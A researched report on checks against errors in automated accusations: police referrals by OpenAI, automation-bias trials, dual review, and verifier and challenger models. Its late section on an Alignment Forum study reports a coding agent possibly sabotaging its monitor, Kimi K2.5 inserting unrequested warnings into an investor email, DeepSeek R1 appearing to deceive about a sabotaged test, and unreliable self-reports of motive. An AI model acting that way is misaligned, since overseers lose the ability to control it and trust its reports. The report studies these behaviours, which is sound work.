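The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. Suppose one in 1,000 users whose messages lead to such a discussion will go on to attack someone, and that a police history like hers is 100 times as common among those users as among the rest. Learning of the history would then raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 9%. Neither organisation could have made that calculation alone, and OpenAI could not have learned of the history without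 telling the police whom it was asking about.

This is a strong argument for lowering the referral threshold, if the police treat a referral as a lead. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary conversation with a police officer, a referral is justified when the probability of an attack is about 0.1%, even though 999 of every 1,000 people referred would be harmless. It would not be justified at that probability if the police responded by breaking down the door. OpenAI does not control how the police respond, so it cannot set a sensible threshold without knowing what they will do.

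Milder measures need even less evidence, because a mistake may annoy a novelist but will not bring the police to her home. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give more guarded answers when recent conversations contained warning signs. OpenAI also said it was working on ways to end conversations in which a user seemed fixated on violence.

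British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. A broad duty could give companies a reason to refer almost everyone to the police, since the companies would be liable for missed attacks but users would be the ones harmed by false referrals.

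### What nobody knows about false referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so readers cannot tell how many referrals concerned real dangers or whether the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027.

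Some of the 200 are almost certainly mistakes. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more users to be wrongly flagged as OpenAI tightens its rules. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automated searches for child abuse images flagged parents who had photographed their children in the bath. A program that reads violent messages must also distinguish threats from role-play or fantasy. The Canadian government has asked OpenAI to re-examine conversations the company had flagged earlier, which could lead to both overdue warnings and new errors.

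Monitoring conversations for signs of danger also intrudes on the privacy of users who are never reported. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees little difference between monitoring chatbot conversations and having Google read people's emails and report on them, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. People frightened by their own thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot if they expect a visit from the police, and the company would then lose the warning signs it was looking for.

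Political pressure mostly favors more reporting. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicted that once people knew an AI system could inform the police, legislators would insist that it do so. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation within weeks of the shooting, although he wanted the company to report its users, not the model to do so by itself.

Counting false referrals will be difficult even when OpenAI publishes more. A referral that leads to no charges may have been a mistake, or it may have led to a police visit that persuaded someone to abandon an attack. Independent reviewers could read a random sample of the referred conversations, mixed with flagged conversations that OpenAI did not refer, without knowing which were which. They could judge how often the company had applied its criteria correctly, both when it referred a conversation and when it did not. For each referral,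 the police could report whether they already knew the person and what they did next.

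## Which checks on reasoning reduce errors

The usual check on an automated accusation is a person who reviews it. OpenAI's employees read flagged conversations before the company calls the police, and HMRC maintains that its staff made each decision to suspend Child Benefit. Review protects the accused only if reviewers notice when the program is wrong. Agencies can't easily measure how often reviewers notice, because nobody knows for certain which flags were mistaken. Researchers therefore run trials in which they plant the mistakes.

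### Reviewing a machine's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases, after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Consulting the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

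Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for physicians given error-free suggestions and 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Three of the six cases had sound suggestions in both groups, so if the errors lowered scores only in the other three, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases.

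The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help that the second group missed rather than harm from bad advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did even worse. They graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

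| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also set a lower limit on how informative a reviewer's agreement is. If every mistake in the inexperienced group matched the wrong suggestion, these readers agreed with 79.7% of right suggestions and 80.2% of wrong ones. Their agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a patient would learn nothing from a radiologist's confirmation of the result. For the very experienced readers, the ratio would be 82.3 / 54.5, or about 1.5. The real ratios were higher if some mistakes differed from the wrong suggestion.

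The effect may be smaller in ordinary work. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a benefits office would have to measure it among its own staff.

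Asking the program to explain itself can backfire, since a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, reviews the research on people and reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the program's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, a flag on the claim of Ruth, the invented benefit claimant, should come with the payroll entry and her former employer's phone number, because a paragraph on why her earnings pattern looks suspicious would be much harder to check.

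### Two reviewers instead of one

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face. It will bar organisations from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the text on activemind.legal, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt its police, even though they can do far more harm with a wrong match than a casino, which would have to follow the rule.

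The rule does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union published an amending regulation that postponed it and most other duties for high-risk systems of this kind. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The value of a second reviewer depends on what both reviewers have already seen. Suppose a face match is 20% likely to be right. A reviewer who compares the photographs carefully confirms 90% of right matches and 20% of wrong ones, so her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If she sees the word "match" first and accepts it half the time without really looking, she confirms 95% of right matches and 60% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

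| How the two reviewers work | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that a match both confirm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both compare the photographs carefully | 20 | 84% |
| Each accepts half the matches without looking | 2.5 | 39% |
| The second also copies the first | 1.6 | 28% |

As with line-ups, even the 84% is too high if a close resemblance could fool both reviewers. The word "separately" in the Act suggests that the second reviewer should not just follow the first, but the paragraph does not require anyone to hide the program's score.

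The Act also expects people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on those systems. The Pakistani physicians did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training, though the training may have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group for comparison. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, let alone test for it. One workable test would be to include pairs of photographs known to show different people among those sent for review. If reviewers confirm many of these pairs as matches, their signatures are weak evidence that a match is correct.

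### Controlling the order of information

Reviewers can stay independent by forming their own view before they see the program's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The same people preferred and trusted the designs that let them see the advice first, so an agency that chose its software by staff preference would probably choose a version that protects less against wrong advice.

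In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match in a real case some years earlier. Without revealing this, the researchers said the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombings, and asked the examiners to ignore that and judge the prints themselves. Only one examiner still called them a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. This suggests that the story influenced their judgments, although the study had only five examiners and the story was unusually strong.

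Dror and others later proposed linear sequential unmasking, which works roughly as follows:

1. A case manager removes information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a suspect's confession.
2. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone, and writes down its features.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison leads the examiner to revise the earlier notes, the file must show what changed.

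The order in which an examiner views fingerprints matters because a suspect's clear print can suggest features in a smudged one. A police officer checking a face match could similarly describe the man in the footage before opening the candidate's photograph. The officer in Robert Dillon's case would then have had to record whether the man in the footage had a facial scar like Dillon's.

The fingerprint experiment is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't test the remedy. The procedure also needs somebody to control the file, which is difficult in a small office where the same official receives the flag, phones the employer and writes the decision. The official also needs some context, because they can't judge whether a payment is holiday pay without knowing when Ruth lost her job.

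*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a recent trial in which 70 American clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could change their answers. Both groups also got a summary of where their analysis and the AI's disagreed. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians without AI. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored nearly nine points higher than the clinician-first group.

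That seems to be only weak evidence against answering first, because the AI scored 87% by itself and clinicians who followed it were usually right to. The trial did not include planted errors, so it provides little evidence about which order protects people from a program that is wrong. Having clinicians answer first did let the researchers see what the AI changed. After clinicians saw the AI's view, scores for diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An agency that records its officials' first opinions could make the same count.

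The clinician's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial, and the sample is small, but the difference is large. If an official pastes a draft fraud finding into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may repeat the draft's conclusion.

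### Considering the opposite

Once an official has seen the flag, it is too late to hide it. The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for people who already hold a view. In their 1984 experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Telling some of them to be as fair as possible made little difference. Others evaluated the research more evenly when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

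An official who is inclined to dismiss good evidence can ask whether she would have doubted it if it had supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose Ruth's former employer confirms that the March payment was holiday pay, and the official suspects him of covering for Ruth. If the official would have believed him had he said it was wages, she is holding the two answers to different standards.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) list this method among the better-tested remedies for confirmation bias in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They also describe a video game that measured players' bias and gave them feedback, with effects that lasted at least two months after a single session. The prompts described earlier, which tell language models to try opposite cases, are similar, but none of these methods supplies missing evidence.

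### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed a more elaborate method for intelligence analysts, and American and British government manuals recommend it. An analyst who uses it takes these steps:

1. List every explanation that could be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
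4. Set aside items that fit all the explanations, since they can't help to choose between them.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, and ignore how much evidence is in its favour.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one doubtful item, and note what future evidence would change it.

In the building firm example, the AI agent found twelve payments to a supplier with no address. Further searches showed that every payment was for £400, there were no invoices, and no other supplier used the same bank account. In the matrix, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

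| Evidence | A manager's fake company | A man who clears rubble | A known supplier entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No address on file | C | C | C |
| One payment a month | C | C | C |
| Every payment is £400 | C | I | C |
| No invoices | C | I | I |
| Bank account not used by other suppliers | C | C | I |
| Items against | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The matrix usefully discards the missing address, which fits all three explanations even though it first made the agent suspicious. But the method then picks the fake company, and this may be badly wrong. Suppose, ignoring the third explanation, that £400 payments and missing invoices are each three times as common among fake suppliers as among genuine traders. If the two are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 9. If one in 100 suppliers without an address is fake, the probability of fraud is still only about 8%. Counting the items of evidence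 against each explanation ignores how strong they are and how rare fraud is. The finance director would do better to ask the site foreman whether a van comes every month.

Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen 25 a half-day of training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, how common each was in each tribe, and the size of each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, he was most likely to be a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

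| | Trained analysts | Untrained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of how well the facts distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training made analysts pay more attention to which facts were informative, but it did not make them more accurate. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Ignoring the base rates hurt accuracy in this task. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the facts alone supported the Acanda about as strongly as the Conda. The Conda were the better answer because there were six times as many Conda as Acanda.

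Few analysts used the method as Heuer intended. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and only one applied the scoring rule in the same way throughout. Even if the trial tested poor training rather than the method, an agency would probably get similar results, because it would have to use the method with ordinary staff and a short course.

With 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also received all the facts at once and had no chance to become attached to an early suspect, so the trial is weak evidence on whether the matrix helps someone who has already settled on a culprit. An earlier study by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 people, presented evidence in stages. The method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the experienced group was less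 biased to begin with.

In the tribe task, even the most probable answer had only a 46% chance of being true. A matrix can rank explanations, but an official who wants to act on the top-ranked one still needs to know whether its probability passes the threshold for action.

### A second model as verifier

Developers can build similar checks into the AI system, such as a verifier, which is a separate model that examines the first model's answer and warns the user if it looks wrong. The warning changes what users see, which *Trusting the Tool* and several of the trials above treat as the source of over-reliance.

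The best evidence comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It repeated the Pakistani design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw only the suggestions. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case. The light showed the average rating that three language models from different families gave the suggestion. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

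The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the lights. A verifier can also do harm if all the models share the first one's mistake, because a green light then gives the physician another reason to believe it. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because they learn from much of the same text. Like human reviewers, the checking models shouldn't see how confident the first model was.

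### Letting the system decline to answer

Abstention means that a program returns no answer when it is unsure and passes the case to a person. It is meant to reduce forced guesses. In the medical tests described earlier, models often guessed when no option was correct, even when the prompt encouraged caution. A model that has committed to a wrong hypothesis may be too confident to abstain.

Human review also depends on what the reviewer is shown. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's two best answers made them more accurate where the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers found no such imbalance when they instead gave people smaller parts of the question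 and hid the model's answers. A benefits program that has low confidence in its answer about Ruth should therefore send an official a smaller question, such as what the March payment was for, and leave its own guess out of the file.

Abstention only postpones the decision, so it helps Ruth only if the agency keeps paying her while her case waits in a queue.

### Assigning a challenger

A third design assigns one part of the system to disagree. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Microsoft and described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a game in which the player starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second model holds the full file and reveals each further finding only when the player asks for it. Each test costs what an American hospital would charge, and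 the player decides when to stop and name the disease.

In Microsoft's system, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities. The second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third, the challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

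| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right answer for $795.

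The comparison with doctors is the least informative, although it attracted the most attention. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and saw only the 56 most recent cases. The comparison with o3 alone is fairer because only the procedure changed. A single panel without a budget was 3.3 points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and cost 40% less. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

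Nori and colleagues report that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course where o3 alone stuck to its first impression. But they introduced all five roles together and describe no version that removes only the challenger, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from that role. Since one model plays every role, the challenger may also miss the same errors as the doctor it is supposed to check.

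The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, because every patient in the game was ill. This is the most serious gap in applying their findings to accusations.

PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports on a later study that came a little closer to ordinary practice by using questions family doctors had sent to specialists. In that study, combinations of several AI agents did less harm than single models. The researchers still wanted human oversight, and warned that doctors are more likely to miss the errors of a system that is usually right.

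### Testing rival explanations on a suspect program

Sometimes the behavior under investigation is an AI system's. Suppose a company's coding agent puts a bug into the software that monitors it. Before deciding what to do, the company needs to know whether the agent was trying to escape oversight or made an ordinary programming mistake. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Aditya and Gerson investigate several such cases by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model.

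In one experiment, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main customer was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. The reason might have been human rights, the law, the investors' money, or a guess that the files were meant as a hint about what to do.

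The researchers first replaced the surveillance material with something dull, and the warnings stopped, which confirmed that the material was the trigger. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, so ethics was the largest influence but not the only one. The model warned a company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%, which suggests that who had money at stake also mattered. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

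The model's account of its motives was unreliable. It cited many reasons at once, and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect. In another case, DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to deceive people about a sabotaged test. The researchers had written earlier behaviour into the model's history, and they traced the apparent deception to a tendency to stay consistent with that behaviour. This looks more like lock-in than a deliberate plan to deceive.

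Changing one detail in the input and rerunning the program is a stronger check than a matrix of hypotheses, because each explanation leads to a prediction that the next run can refute. But the researchers note that deleting a paragraph about human rights also makes the file shorter and less alarming, so an investigator can't be sure that only one thing has changed. They recommend combining methods whose errors are unrelated, as a detective would with a face match and phone records. An agency can't rerun Ruth's March with a different employer, but it could change the employer in her file and rerun the program that flagged her.

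### The checks compared

| Check | Error it targets | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | The program's mistakes | Good evidence that reviewers often miss them | Staff time on every case |
| Two separate reviewers | One reviewer's carelessness | Weak; depends on how independent they are | Twice the staff time |
| Deciding before seeing the program's answer | Automation bias | Moderate for reducing over-reliance; no clear gain in accuracy when the AI is good | About a minute a case in one trial; unpopular with users |
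| Sequential unmasking | Irrelevant context | Suggestive for the problem, weaker for the remedy | Someone must control the file |
| Considering the opposite | Dismissing contrary evidence | Moderate, from laboratory experiments | A few minutes |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Attachment to one explanation | Little or no benefit in small trials | Half a day's training, plus a matrix for each case |
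| Warnings from other models | Automation bias | One randomised trial with a modest benefit | Low, but false reassurance is possible |
| Abstention | Forced guesses | Mixed | Delay, and staff for the cases passed on |
| Challenger role | Anchoring | Promising, but not tested separately or on innocent cases | About 15 cents a case for Microsoft's panel |
| Changing one fact and rerunning | Misreading a program's motives | Detailed case studies | Many runs; works only on software |
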